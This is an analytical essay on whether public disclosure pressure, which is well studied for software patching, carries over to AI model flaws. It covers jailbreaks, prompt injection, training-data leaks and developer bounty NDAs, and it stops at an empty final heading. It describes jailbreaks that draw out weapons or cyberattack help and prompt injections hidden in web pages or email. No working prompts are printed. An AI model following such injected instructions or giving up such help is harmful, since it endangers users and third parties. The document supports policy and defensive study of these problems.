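# Does disclosure pressure work on AI model flaws as it does on software?

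## Disclosure pressure and the kinds of AI model flaw

Disclosure pressure is the push for a vendor to fix a flaw because the flaw is public or soon will be. Security researchers have relied on it for decades, reporting software flaws to the vendor and publishing them immediately or after a delay. Researchers now also publish ways to make AI models misbehave, and some want to apply the same practice to AI developers.

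Suppose a researcher publishes two flaws, a memory bug in a widely used program and a jailbreak of a chatbot. The program copies incoming data into a fixed stretch of memory without checking its length, so an overlong message overwrites whatever lies next to it, and a skilled attacker can use that to take over the machine. The jailbreak is a way of prompting the chatbot that gets it to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The program's maker can add the missing length check, release a new version and show that the researcher's test message no longer does anything. The chatbot's maker has no faulty line of code to correct. It can train the model on more examples or put a filter in front of it, after which the jailbreak may work less often or only with different wording. Whether publication gets a fix from both companies, and equally soon, depends on what each stands to lose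 and what each can change.

### How publication presses a vendor

A vendor weighs fixing a reported flaw against its engineers' other work. Publication makes the fix more urgent. Customers and journalists learn that the flaw exists and whose product has it, and attackers who had not found it themselves can start to use it. The vendor's expected loss from lost sales, emergency support and bad press rises until hurrying costs less than waiting.

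Let *L* be the harm the unfixed flaw does to everyone each week, *s* the share of that harm that comes back to the vendor, and *c* the vendor's cost of fixing the flaw a week sooner. Roughly, the vendor gains by hurrying when *sL* > *c*.

But *s* starts out small. *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier, argues that a software flaw hurts users much more than the company, so a smart vendor treats it as a public-relations problem. By his account, researchers first reported flaws privately, and vendors ignored them. When researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, vendors called it "theoretical". Vendors fixed the flaws only after researchers published everything. A private report changes neither *s* nor *L*, while full publication raises both. Schneier's account is a practitioner's recollection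 without counts, but economists have measured the effect separately.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a social planner who chooses how long a vendor has before a flaw is published. That choice affects both how quickly the vendor releases a patch and how good the patch is. Quality matters because a first patch can fail to fix the flaw. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in Google's products and other companies' products, reports several cases in which a vendor's initial patch was incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability.

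The jailbreak fits the inequality less well. Attackers who exploit the memory bug harm the program's own customers, who can complain and buy elsewhere. The person who uses a jailbreak is usually the customer, and the person harmed by the chatbot's answer, such as the target of a scam, may never have opened an account. So the harm costs the developer fewer sales, and the pressure has to come from newspapers, regulators or the developer's own wish to look careful.

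*L* also behaves differently. Project Zero argues that publishing an occasional unfixed software bug barely helps attackers in the short run, because its reports typically cover one link in a longer chain and building the rest takes a lot of skill. A published jailbreak prompt may need no such work, because a reader can paste it in. That should strengthen the pressure, but it also makes publication more dangerous. In *Securing AI*, by contrast, CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, called machine-learning exploits brittle and more useful as warnings than as threats. But the obstacles it considered include changing light and noisy sensors, which do not affect someone typing into a chatbot.

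### Threats, deadlines and embargoes

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has mediated between researchers and vendors since 1988, describes the main practices in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately, including a working demonstration, and gives the vendor a day's warning at most. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately first, and the two publish together on an agreed date, usually holding back some technical detail. CERT/CC prefers this term to the older "responsible disclosure", which it finds too vague. If the finder and vendor cannot agree on a date, the case may turn into full disclosure.

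That last possibility makes private reports effective. In 2006 Schneier wrote that full disclosure is the only thing that makes vendors fix security problems. A reply on the security blog *Shostack + Friends* (2006) objected that the *threat* of full disclosure makes vendors act, because they fear its effect on their customers. In an essay the following year, Schneier came close to agreeing, calling the threat "almost as good as actually publishing it", but only as long as researchers really do publish when a vendor stalls. A vendor that believes the disclosure deadline is real will fix the flaw before then, so nobody has to publish an unfixed flaw.

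An embargo is the period in which the people who know about a flaw keep it from the public so that the vendor can fix it. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* treats it as an informal agreement that must eventually end. Anyone involved can propose an embargo, accept or reject it, and later propose a new end date. The old date stands until the parties accept another.

Who sets the disclosure deadline matters a great deal. Before Google Project Zero existed, its researchers spent over a decade practising a kind of coordinated disclosure in which the vendor chose the date. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team now sets the date itself. Its *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days from the private report to release a patch, and the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch so that users have time to install it. If the vendor has not released a patch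 by day 90, the team publishes the details then, unless the vendor can promise a patch within a further 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days to release a patch instead of 90.

Since July 2025, within about a week of each report, Project Zero has also published the vendor's name, the product and the date the deadline expires, without technical details (Willis, 2025). Vendors once dismissed similar bare announcements as theoretical, but these include a date after which the details follow.

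A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids the researcher to reveal the findings, often with a reward for silence or a penalty for breach, and it need not end when the vendor fixes the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic attach such terms to their bounty programmes for jailbreaks that draw out help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks that it has already resolved. A researcher who signs cannot use a publication date to press the developer for a fix, though the developer may still fix the flaw promptly for its own reasons.

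### What a fix can touch

A chatbot's behaviour comes out of several layers, and a developer can respond to a published jailbreak at any of them. At the bottom are the weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds to any input. Developers train the weights to refuse dangerous requests, and changing what the model itself has learned means training it further. System instructions are text that the developer places ahead of every conversation and can rewrite without any training. Safety classifiers are smaller models that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. As CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes it, developers put classifiers on the inputs, on the outputs and on the main model's internal activations, so that a harmful request has to get past several systems. (CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington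 think tank.)

Monitoring consists of the logs and alerts that staff use to notice misuse the other layers let through. Account controls determine who may use the model. They let a developer ban a user, require proof of identity before granting access to a risky capability, or withdraw the model from the public. None of these measures changes how the model would answer the same prompt from someone who still has access.

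Because an AI product can include safeguards around its model, a flaw in the model need not be a flaw in the product. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a developer that pairs a language model capable of producing hate speech with a hate-speech detector. The model's documentation should list hate speech as a possible output, and the whole system's documentation should state that the detector blocks it. Hate speech from the model alone would then be a documented possibility, so a researcher would have found something new only by getting it out of the finished product.

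How many users a fix reaches depends on who holds the model. The developer of a hosted model can change it for everyone at once, so there is no equivalent of the 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing patches. But users cannot tell which version they are talking to, as Cattell and colleagues point out, and after a fix nobody outside the developer can reproduce the original problem.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer can release a better version, but people can keep using the old one, and whoever runs the model decides whether to run classifiers alongside it. Publishing a flaw may still push the developer to improve its next release, but it cannot protect anyone from the copies already downloaded.

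### Jailbreaks, injections, failures and leaks

Jailbreaks differ most in the range of harmful requests they work on. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few requests, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of them. CNAS gives the example of a text from ChatGPT's early days that users could add to almost any forbidden question. Developers have made universal jailbreaks much harder to find, though very unevenly. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and Grok's weakest area cost $24. These figures cover only the attacks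 that FAR.AI tried, so a cleverer attacker might pay less. Still, they suggest that a jailbreak fix is better thought of as making attacks more expensive than as making them impossible.

Prompt injection has a different victim, the model's user. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read for that user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. The risk depends on what the model can reach. Cattell and colleagues observe that it may be small for a basic chatbot, but that a system with access to somebody's email or calendar must have defences. They cite Microsoft's bounty programme, which excludes prompt injections unless the attacker obtains other users' privileged information.

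Safety failures are harmful behaviour in ordinary use, without an attacker. They are awkward to report because everyone expects a statistical model to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that it let one unwanted email through is nearly useless to the vendor, and even thousands of missed emails may change little. They consider a report valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter. When nobody is trying to evade a system, they want its mistakes assessed together, in a fair sample, before anyone treats them as an issue that needs attention. Some outputs are so bad that a single instance is enough, but that threshold differs by product, and the developer holds most of the data needed to set it. A developer facing an embarrassing screenshot can often reply, truthfully or not, that it shows a rare error.

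A leak can expose parts of a model's training data or let an outsider copy the model itself. ChatGPT reproduced training data in a 2023 attack, and the people who discovered the attack told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days, as they might have with a software bug. According to Cattell and colleagues, the first entry for a machine-learning model in the security industry's catalogue of vulnerabilities concerned the second kind of leak. Outsiders could use the classification scores from Proofpoint's email filter to build an imitation of it, and the remedy was to limit the information the filter returned. The developer is the main victim of this second kind of leak, so *s* in the inequality is close to one and the developer hardly needs outside pressure to care.

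| Flaw | Who mostly bears the harm | What a fix would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | People outside the conversation | The system refuses that request however the user phrases it |
| Universal jailbreak | People outside the conversation | The method stops working, along with variants of the published text |
| Prompt injection | The user | The model ignores instructions in material it merely reads, or can reach less |
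| Safety failure | The user, or people the output concerns | The behaviour becomes rarer, through better training data or a filter |
| Training-data leak | People whose data the model memorised | Filters stop the model from reciting the data; removing it takes retraining |
| Theft of the model | The developer | The service reveals less; copies already made stay out |

### Why "flaw" and not "vulnerability"

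The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, the security industry's catalogue, defines a vulnerability fairly strictly, as a weakness in software, hardware or a service that somebody can exploit to damage the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of the component. A memory bug easily qualifies. A chatbot that a user has talked into explaining how to make a poison fits less well, because it has leaked no confidential information and is still available. One could argue that its integrity has suffered, but the argument isn't straightforward. A hiring model that marks down one group of applicants fits even worse, since nobody attacked it.

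Cattell and colleagues therefore propose the word "flaw" for unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The definition does not require an attacker or a breach, so it covers every row of the table. Others have adopted the word. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls for standard templates for "flaw reports", and *FLARE-AI* (2026), an open-source tool from researchers at several American universities, is short for "Flaw Reporting for AI".

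This definition is broader but less firm, because it judges a model against the developer's own account of what the model is for. A developer can therefore shrink the set of possible flaws by promising little. Cattell and colleagues note that Mistral released a base model, meant for others to build on, with a description so sparse that hardly anything could count as violating it. They propose having independent adjudicators settle disputes and widening a model's scope as people find common uses for it.

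Whether a model's behaviour counts as a flaw can depend on what the model was intended to do, as a dispute in June 2026 shows. US officials received reports that researchers had jailbroken Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5 and obtained information useful for cyberattacks. The government called it a jailbreak, while Anthropic, according to CNAS, conceded only "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read the White House's report at Anthropic's request and says the company did not pay her. She told *The Atlantic* that the behaviour was "the model working as intended" for defensive work (quoted in Willison, 2026), which would mean there was no flaw to patch.

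What a developer calls a flaw also decides whether a report of it reaches anyone. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. When a software vendor tells Project Zero that it will not fix a bug, the team publishes the details immediately, reasoning that a bug that is not a security problem needs no secrecy. A researcher with a jailbreak that elicits weapons instructions could respond to a developer's refusal in the same way, but publishing would give everyone the method while it still works on the model.

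## What studies of software patching found

### The main estimate

Most of what economists know about how strongly disclosure pressure affects software vendors comes from one data set. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang compiled it from 2001 to 2003 records of CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued security flaws. They studied how long vendors took to release patches and whether publishing a flaw before its patch came out affected that time.

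The study used a survival model, the kind that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. Some flaws still had no patch when the study ended, and those tend to be the slow cases, so a plain average of patch times would have been misleading. In the model, a flaw "survives" until the vendor patches it. The model estimates the hazard, which is the chance that the vendor releases a patch today given that it hasn't done so yet. A flaw with no patch at the end of the study still counts, as one that survived at least that long. If someone publishes a privately reported flaw on day 20 and no patch is out, the flaw counts as private for 20 days and as public from then on.

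*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) reported that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch almost 29 days sooner. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), reported that the instantaneous probability of a patch "rises by nearly two and a half times". This nearly matches the 137% figure if it means that the probability rises *to* almost 2.5 times its earlier level, since 137% more is 2.37 times as much. Rounding or four years of revision could explain the remaining difference. The journal version also repeated the analysis on a second public data set, with consistent results.

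Both versions found that vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and that open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones. Vendors were also slower to patch flaws that had not come through CERT/CC. The 2006 paper suggests that CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and sent them useful analysis, so who reports a flaw seems to matter as well as whether the public knows about it.

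### A hazard ratio in days

The 2.37 is a hazard ratio. It compares how likely a patch is on any given day, so it does not mean that 137% more flaws eventually get a patch.

Suppose a vendor with a private report of a flaw has a 2% chance of releasing the patch each day. The patch will take 50 days on average (1 ÷ 0.02). Publication multiplies the daily chance by 2.37, to 4.74%, which cuts the average to 21 days. After 30 days, 55% of the vendor's privately reported flaws would still be unpatched, compared with 23% of its public ones.

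The same ratio gives very different savings for other vendors. A vendor with a 0.5% daily chance of patching would take 84 days instead of 200, while one that already patches in ten days would save less than six. A vendor's daily chance also changes over time, because patches take time to write and many companies release them on a fixed day each month. So it would be a mistake to apply the 29-day figure to another industry, and even the ratio may not hold there.

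### Which flaws people publish

Derek Jones, who writes about the evidence behind software engineering, reanalyzed the study's shared data in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), on his blog The Shape of Code. He first plotted the raw survival curves, which showed that public flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones, the opposite of what we would expect if disclosure pressure worked.

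Jones attributes this to selection. People who find a flaw that could do serious damage tend to report it privately, and vendors work on the dangerous flaws first. The public group therefore contains many minor flaws that vendors would have left for later anyway. To check this, he fitted a survival model that controlled for severity, year, vendor size and whether the software was open source. He estimated that vendors took about 35% longer on average to patch privately disclosed flaws, and 63% longer in a revised model. He put the gain from publication at around 90% for the least severe flaws and 13% for the most severe.

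Jones's conclusion, however, contradicts his description of how he coded disclosure. The event in this model is the patch, so a ratio above one means that the patch comes sooner. The rest of his table fits this reading, since severe flaws and open-source products both have ratios above one, and Arora and colleagues found that vendors patched both faster. Jones says that his disclosure variable is 1 for private flaws and 0 for public ones. If so, his average ratio of 1.35 means that vendors patched private flaws at a 35% higher rate, or in about a quarter less time, and his conclusion is backwards. If he described the coding the wrong way round, his result agrees with Arora and colleagues in direction but is much smaller.

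The average also combines very different yearly ratios. For a flaw of average severity, Jones's equation gives a ratio of about 2.8 for 2001, 1.4 for 2002 and 0.7 for 2003, so the effect changes direction within the three years whichever way he coded the variable. Jones calls the model's quality very poor. He gives no confidence bounds for the averages and describes them as hand waving.

The reanalysis doesn't confirm the published estimate, but it does show how much the result depends on adjusting for who publishes which flaws. The raw curves alone would lead an analyst to conclude that publication slows vendors down. In Jones's averages, the difference between public and private flaws shrinks as severity rises, under any reading of the coding. That makes sense if vendors were already hurrying to patch severe flaws.

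Finders did not choose at random which flaws to publish, and adjusting for severity does not account for their reasons either. Publishing because a vendor has stalled for months makes publication look less effective than it is, since that vendor was already slow, while publishing when a patch is nearly ready makes it look more effective.

### How long to keep the flaw secret

Even if publication works, publishing immediately may not be best. Arora, Telang and Xu model a planner who sets the time between telling the vendor about a flaw and telling everyone else. A vendor left to itself will typically patch later than would be best for society, because it bears only part of its users' losses, so the planner should shorten that period to hurry the vendor. They also find that a longer period does not always lead to a better patch.

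Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, use λ for the share of users' losses that the vendor bears, which is close to *s* in the earlier inequality. They say λ varies with the kind of flaw, the strength of competition and users' readiness to punish the vendor.

A simplified version of the planner's problem, with invented numbers, shows why the length of the period matters. Finishing a patch in *t* weeks costs the vendor 36/*t*, so faster patches cost more. Attackers do 1 unit of harm a week while the flaw is secret and 9 units a week once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of that harm.

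With no deadline, the vendor minimises 36/*t* + *t*/4, where *t* is the number of weeks it takes to patch, and so takes 12 weeks. Society would do best with a patch after 6 weeks, when the patch takes 6 units of work and the harm comes to 6 units. If the planner sets a deadline of 6 weeks, the vendor meets it, because being a week late would save it less than 1 unit of work and add 2.25 units to the harm it bears.

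If the finder publishes immediately, the vendor patches in 4 weeks, the fastest of the three cases. But users are exposed to a public flaw for those 4 weeks, and the total cost is 45 instead of 12, which makes this the worst of the three policies. Any deadline between 4 and 12 weeks gets a patch exactly on time, and any deadline shorter than 4 weeks only adds exposure.

### What publication costs the vendor

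Telang and Wattal tried to measure one part of λ, the reaction of investors. They collected 146 vulnerability announcements affecting 18 publicly traded vendors over more than five years, from newspapers and sources such as CERT. They did an event study, which compares a share price's movement on the day of the news with its expected movement without the news. On average the vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value that day. The loss was about 0.8 percentage points larger when the vendor had no patch ready. It was also larger for severe flaws and for flaws that could expose confidential data. The loss was no larger when an outsider found the flaw than when the vendor did.

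The study's average equals $0.86 billion per announcement. At 0.63%, that implies an average company value of around $137 billion, so the dollar figure applies to very large companies. The study also covered only flaws that newspapers or CERT had reported. Most flaws attract much less attention and presumably cost vendors much less.

The finding about patches is more useful for understanding deadlines. A vendor can't undo the announcement of a flaw, but it can avoid the extra loss from having no patch by releasing one the same day. This gives it a reason to meet the finder's deadline, which coordinated disclosure depends on.

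Governments can also increase the vendor's share of the loss. In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) fitted another survival model to records from the National Vulnerability Database, the United States Computer Emergency Readiness Team and vendors' websites. Vendors patched faster under legislative pressure. They also patched flaws that threatened confidentiality or integrity faster than flaws that threatened availability, such as those that let an attacker crash a server. Temizkan and colleagues conclude that regulation can move vendors towards what is best for society. Their data are observational, like those of Arora and colleagues, but the result on legislative pressure fits the theory, since a law that makes a vendor pay for its users' losses raises λ directly.

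### Whether publication brings more attacks

The usual objection to publishing flaws is that attackers read the reports too. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Nandkumar, Arora and Telang, 2006) compared attacks on secret flaws, public flaws without a patch, and public flaws with a patch. The patched flaws attracted the most attacks on average.

A patch can increase attacks because it shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users take a long time to install it. When the vendor patched a previously unknown flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, the patch reduced attacks, though they crept up again afterwards. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly.

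On this evidence, publishing an unpatched flaw looks less dangerous than its critics feared. But the study is from 2006, and averages over many flaws are a poor guide to a single disastrous one. Attackers can also exploit flaws that nobody has published. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 zero-days, flaws that attackers were using before a patch existed, in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. These are only the cases that Google's threat analysts tracked, and they don't show whether publication would have raised or lowered the number.

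### How long vendors take now

The best recent figures come from Google Project Zero, which measures the time from its private report to the vendor's fix. Schoen (2022) analysed the 376 flaws that the team reported under its standard deadline between 2019 and 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 and declined to fix 14. Fixes took 61 days on average, with 84% arriving by day 90 and another 10% within the 14-day extension that vendors could request.

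Linux took 25 days on average to fix a flaw, Google 44, Apple 69, Microsoft 83 and Oracle 109, though Oracle's figure is based on seven flaws. Schoen suspects that Microsoft's monthly release day makes it harder for the company to meet deadlines.

In open-source browsers, most of the delay came after developers had written the fix. They took about 9 days on average to make a patch public in the source code, then another 37 to release a version containing it. For Apple's WebKit, the engine behind Safari, those two stages took 12 and 61 days.

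Google Project Zero hasn't published a full analysis since, but it lists newer reports in *Reporting Transparency 2025* and *Reporting Transparency*, which covers 2026. Averaging the fix times in these lists extends the series.

| Flaws reported in | Fixed flaws counted | Average days from private report to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 199 | 67 |
| 2020 | 87 | 54 |
| 2021 | 63 | 52 |
| June to December 2025 | 37 | 81 |
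| January to early November 2026 | 57 | 48 |

The last two rows don't show vendors getting slower and then faster. Three flaws in one component, BigWave, took about 200 days each and raised the 2025 average, which is about 70 days without them. The 2026 average is too low because it leaves out flaws that were still open on November 3. Of these, 44 were within their deadline and six were past it, and the slowest will raise the average. Arora and colleagues used a survival model because of the same problem. Five of the six overdue flaws are in Android or Pixel, Google's own products.

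The 2025 list offers slight evidence that vendors work to the deadline, as in the invented example above. Microsoft fixed twelve of the listed flaws, each in 75 to 103 days, which is close to day 90 and within the extension that ended on day 104. Seven of the fixes came out on one day in October, so the release schedule partly explains the timing. In 2026, Microsoft fixed two flaws, one in 8 days and the other in 19.

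None of this measures the effect of the deadline, since Google Project Zero has no comparison group of flaws reported without one. Schoen warns that the team's reports may get faster treatment than other people's because vendors know it will publish. Project Zero gives one before-and-after example, an unnamed vendor that became 40% faster at responding, but other changes at the company over several years may have contributed.

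### The 2026 argument over 90 days

The case for keeping a flaw secret for 90 days depends on it staying secret. In spring 2026 Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argued that because of AI, this could no longer be assumed. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarises his evidence. He had reported a flaw that let anyone buy from an online shop without paying, and the shop told him he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He also took a published patch for React, a widely used web framework, and with a language model's help built a working attack from it in 30 minutes, a task that used to take experienced engineers days.

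His most striking case is a Linux flaw known as Dirty Frag. The researcher who found it had agreed on a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions so they could prepare patches together. Other people independently discovered the same class of flaw and published it within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready. Attackers were using it within a day.

Anand chose only three cases, but Project Zero reached a similar view in November 2026 and dropped its 90+30 policy. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team now publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists, and no longer allows an extra 30 days for users to install the patch. The deadline falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. The team now assumes attackers can exploit a flaw as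 soon as the patch appears, so withholding the details for another month only gives users a false sense of secrecy. It is also finding several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and it says it can no longer negotiate over each one.

Anthropic announced a similar change in the same month for flaws that its Claude models find in other companies' software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 vendors will get 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, instead of 90. Anthropic will allow longer for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Project Zero, by contrast, doesn't vary its deadline by severity, arguing that severity doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw.

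The policies make assumptions about how quickly flaws can be fixed as well as how quickly they can be found. Anthropic argues that models can now help write fixes, so vendors should need less time. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion, leaving deadlines open-ended by default because OpenAI expected its models to find more complex flaws that would take longer to fix. A lot has changed since then, but the two positions do conflict. If AI speeds up discovery more than repair, vendors will fall further behind, however short the deadline.

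There are already signs that the number of vulnerabilities could overwhelm software maintainers. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* cites a count by the security company VulnCheck of 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. In the same article, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that "the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". But Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reports that Mozilla released 423 security fixes in April 2026.

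In the invented example, suppose attackers rediscover secret flaws more often, so the weekly harm from an unpublished flaw rises, say from 1 unit to 4. The best deadline then drops from 6 weeks to 4, so the people who want shorter embargoes are right about the direction. But a shorter deadline only helps if vendors can respond by patching faster, and this vendor can't profitably patch in less than 4 weeks even when the flaw is public. A 3-week deadline would therefore leave users exposed to a public, unpatched flaw for a week.

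It is unclear whether 30 days is below that floor. By early November, vendors had fixed 57 of the flaws on Project Zero's 2026 list, 19 of them within 30 days and 36 within 60. At that speed, two thirds of the 57 would have become public without a patch under the 2028 rule. But vendors were working to a 90-day deadline and might have moved faster under a shorter one. Project Zero is counting on that, and has given them more than a year to prepare.

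Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* (2026) reports another concern from the vendors Project Zero consulted. They warned that a harsh deadline could make them fix the flaws it reports ahead of more severe ones reported by others. This concern bears on all the estimates in this literature. If engineers drop other security work to meet a publication date, they patch the published flaw sooner and some unpublished flaw later. A study that compares published flaws with private ones will count both changes as a benefit of disclosure.

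### The conditions behind the estimates

All of these figures come from a setting that made pressure easy to apply and measure. Five features of that setting matter most, and any of them could be missing elsewhere.

| Condition | How software met it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw is well defined | Each record describes one flaw, and a tester can check whether it is still there | People can dispute whether the vendor has fixed anything |
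| The vendor can fix it | Vendors fixed 351 of Project Zero's 376 reports from 2019 to 2021 | Publication exposes users and brings no patch |
| A known vendor is responsible | The databases name the vendor or project behind each product | No particular company feels the pressure |
| The fix date is visible | Vendors release patches that outsiders can date and examine | Nobody outside can measure the time to patch or enforce a deadline |
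| The vendor bears some of the loss | Share prices fell, and fell further when no patch was ready | Publication hurts users without moving the vendor |

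## Three views on whether the pressure carries over

People who argue about disclosure for AI mostly disagree about which of those five conditions an AI developer meets. Some think that developers can fix jailbreaks but have avoided the pressure to do so, by binding researchers to secrecy or giving them nowhere to send a report. Others think that jailbreaks can't be patched, so publishing one doesn't speed up a fix and mainly helps people who want to misuse the model. Still others worry that developers respond quickly to publication, but only to the published example.

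### Nowhere to report and no threat to publish

Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the fullest case that disclosure pressure would work on AI developers. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many developers. They start from the claim that a developer who learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it. If so, a jailbreak stays open for months either because nobody managed to report it or because the developer had no reason to hurry, and they describe both problems.

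In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address xAI's bounty programme lists for model problems. He attached redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The two also tried the reporting tools inside Google's products. A user can press a thumbs-down button and pick a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", or fill in a legal form, which warns that Google may take no action. Neither has room for the method that produced the answer, which a developer would need to fix the flaw. The two have often had to contact somebody they knew on the right team, which a stranger can't do.

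Researchers who join the bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks must sign broad NDAs. OpenAI's covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications", and Anthropic's forbids disclosure outside the programme without the company's express consent. A researcher who signs therefore can't set a disclosure deadline the way Project Zero does for software flaws. Those who won't sign can keep quiet, but many post their jailbreaks on X.

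Developers also grade the reports themselves, often against unpublished criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this tempts developers to play down what researchers find, because they like to boast that their models withstood outside testing. Even FAR.AI, which has many contacts at these companies, finds that they dispute its severity ratings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't promise to act on any particular finding.

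Legal fear may also keep developers quiet. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that a developer who documents a model's risks could create evidence for a later negligence suit against it. That would be a reason not to answer private reports. Publication removes that reason, since a developer can hardly claim ignorance of a flaw reported in the newspapers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's best evidence that pressure works is a comparison of two programmes at Anthropic. The programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is closed and secret. The programme for cyberattacks, which covers Claude Fable 5, pays nothing, but it accepts reports from anyone and requires no NDA. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference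 to outside pressure, because Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch.

The comparison supports a weaker claim than the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave need. The pressure came from a government that could take the product off the market, which no researcher can do by setting a publication date. It changed Anthropic's reporting rules, but that doesn't show whether Anthropic now fixes jailbreaks sooner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no fix times for any developer, and complain that NDAs keep them hidden. Their claim that developers can usually fix a jailbreak therefore rests on their experience as testers, which is some evidence, but outsiders can't check it.

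Schneier argued that a threat to publish works only if researchers really do publish when a vendor stalls. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a powerful jailbreak is not safe to post openly before the developer has fixed it. The developer knows this too, so it has little reason to believe a careful researcher who threatens to release a working method for getting weapons instructions, and more reason to believe someone who doesn't mind the consequences.

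Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrowing the NDA. It would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period, and could tell governments and other affected developers immediately. Developers would again have a deadline to fix a flaw before the public heard about it. But researchers would be announcing flaws without details, and software vendors used to dismiss such announcements as "theoretical". To prevent such dismissals, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their severity criteria and let independent experts hear appeals, so that someone other than the developer can confirm that a jailbreak is serious.

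### What the British agencies support

Two British government bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), have backed part of this argument. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post from September 2025, discusses how far security practice can help with AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of AISI thought bounty programmes for jailbreaks could work much like vulnerability disclosure for software. They expected the programmes to help keep safeguards effective after release and to give outside researchers practice.

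Their conditions are fairly demanding. A developer should define the scope clearly, fix the weaknesses its own reviews find before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, adds that it should already have mature security management, because otherwise it might mishandle the reports. A company without this would collect working jailbreaks faster than its staff could deal with them. The two agencies also warned about the cost of sorting reports, and said that a programme does not in itself make a model safer.

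The magazine's headline overstates the agencies' position. The agencies listed as open questions how public such programmes should be and how developers should fix reported weaknesses. They welcomed the programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose NDAs Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to. So the agencies support asking outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which falls well short of supporting a threat to publish.

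AISI's own work suggests that developers sometimes fix flaws without any such threat. Also in September 2025, AISI described how it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, work with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and repair weaknesses. Both companies gave AISI in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. But AISI is a government body that the companies chose to let in, so its experience is little evidence that private cooperation would also work for a stranger who emails them. AISI also gave no fix times, so we can't compare its results with anything.

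### Google's reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

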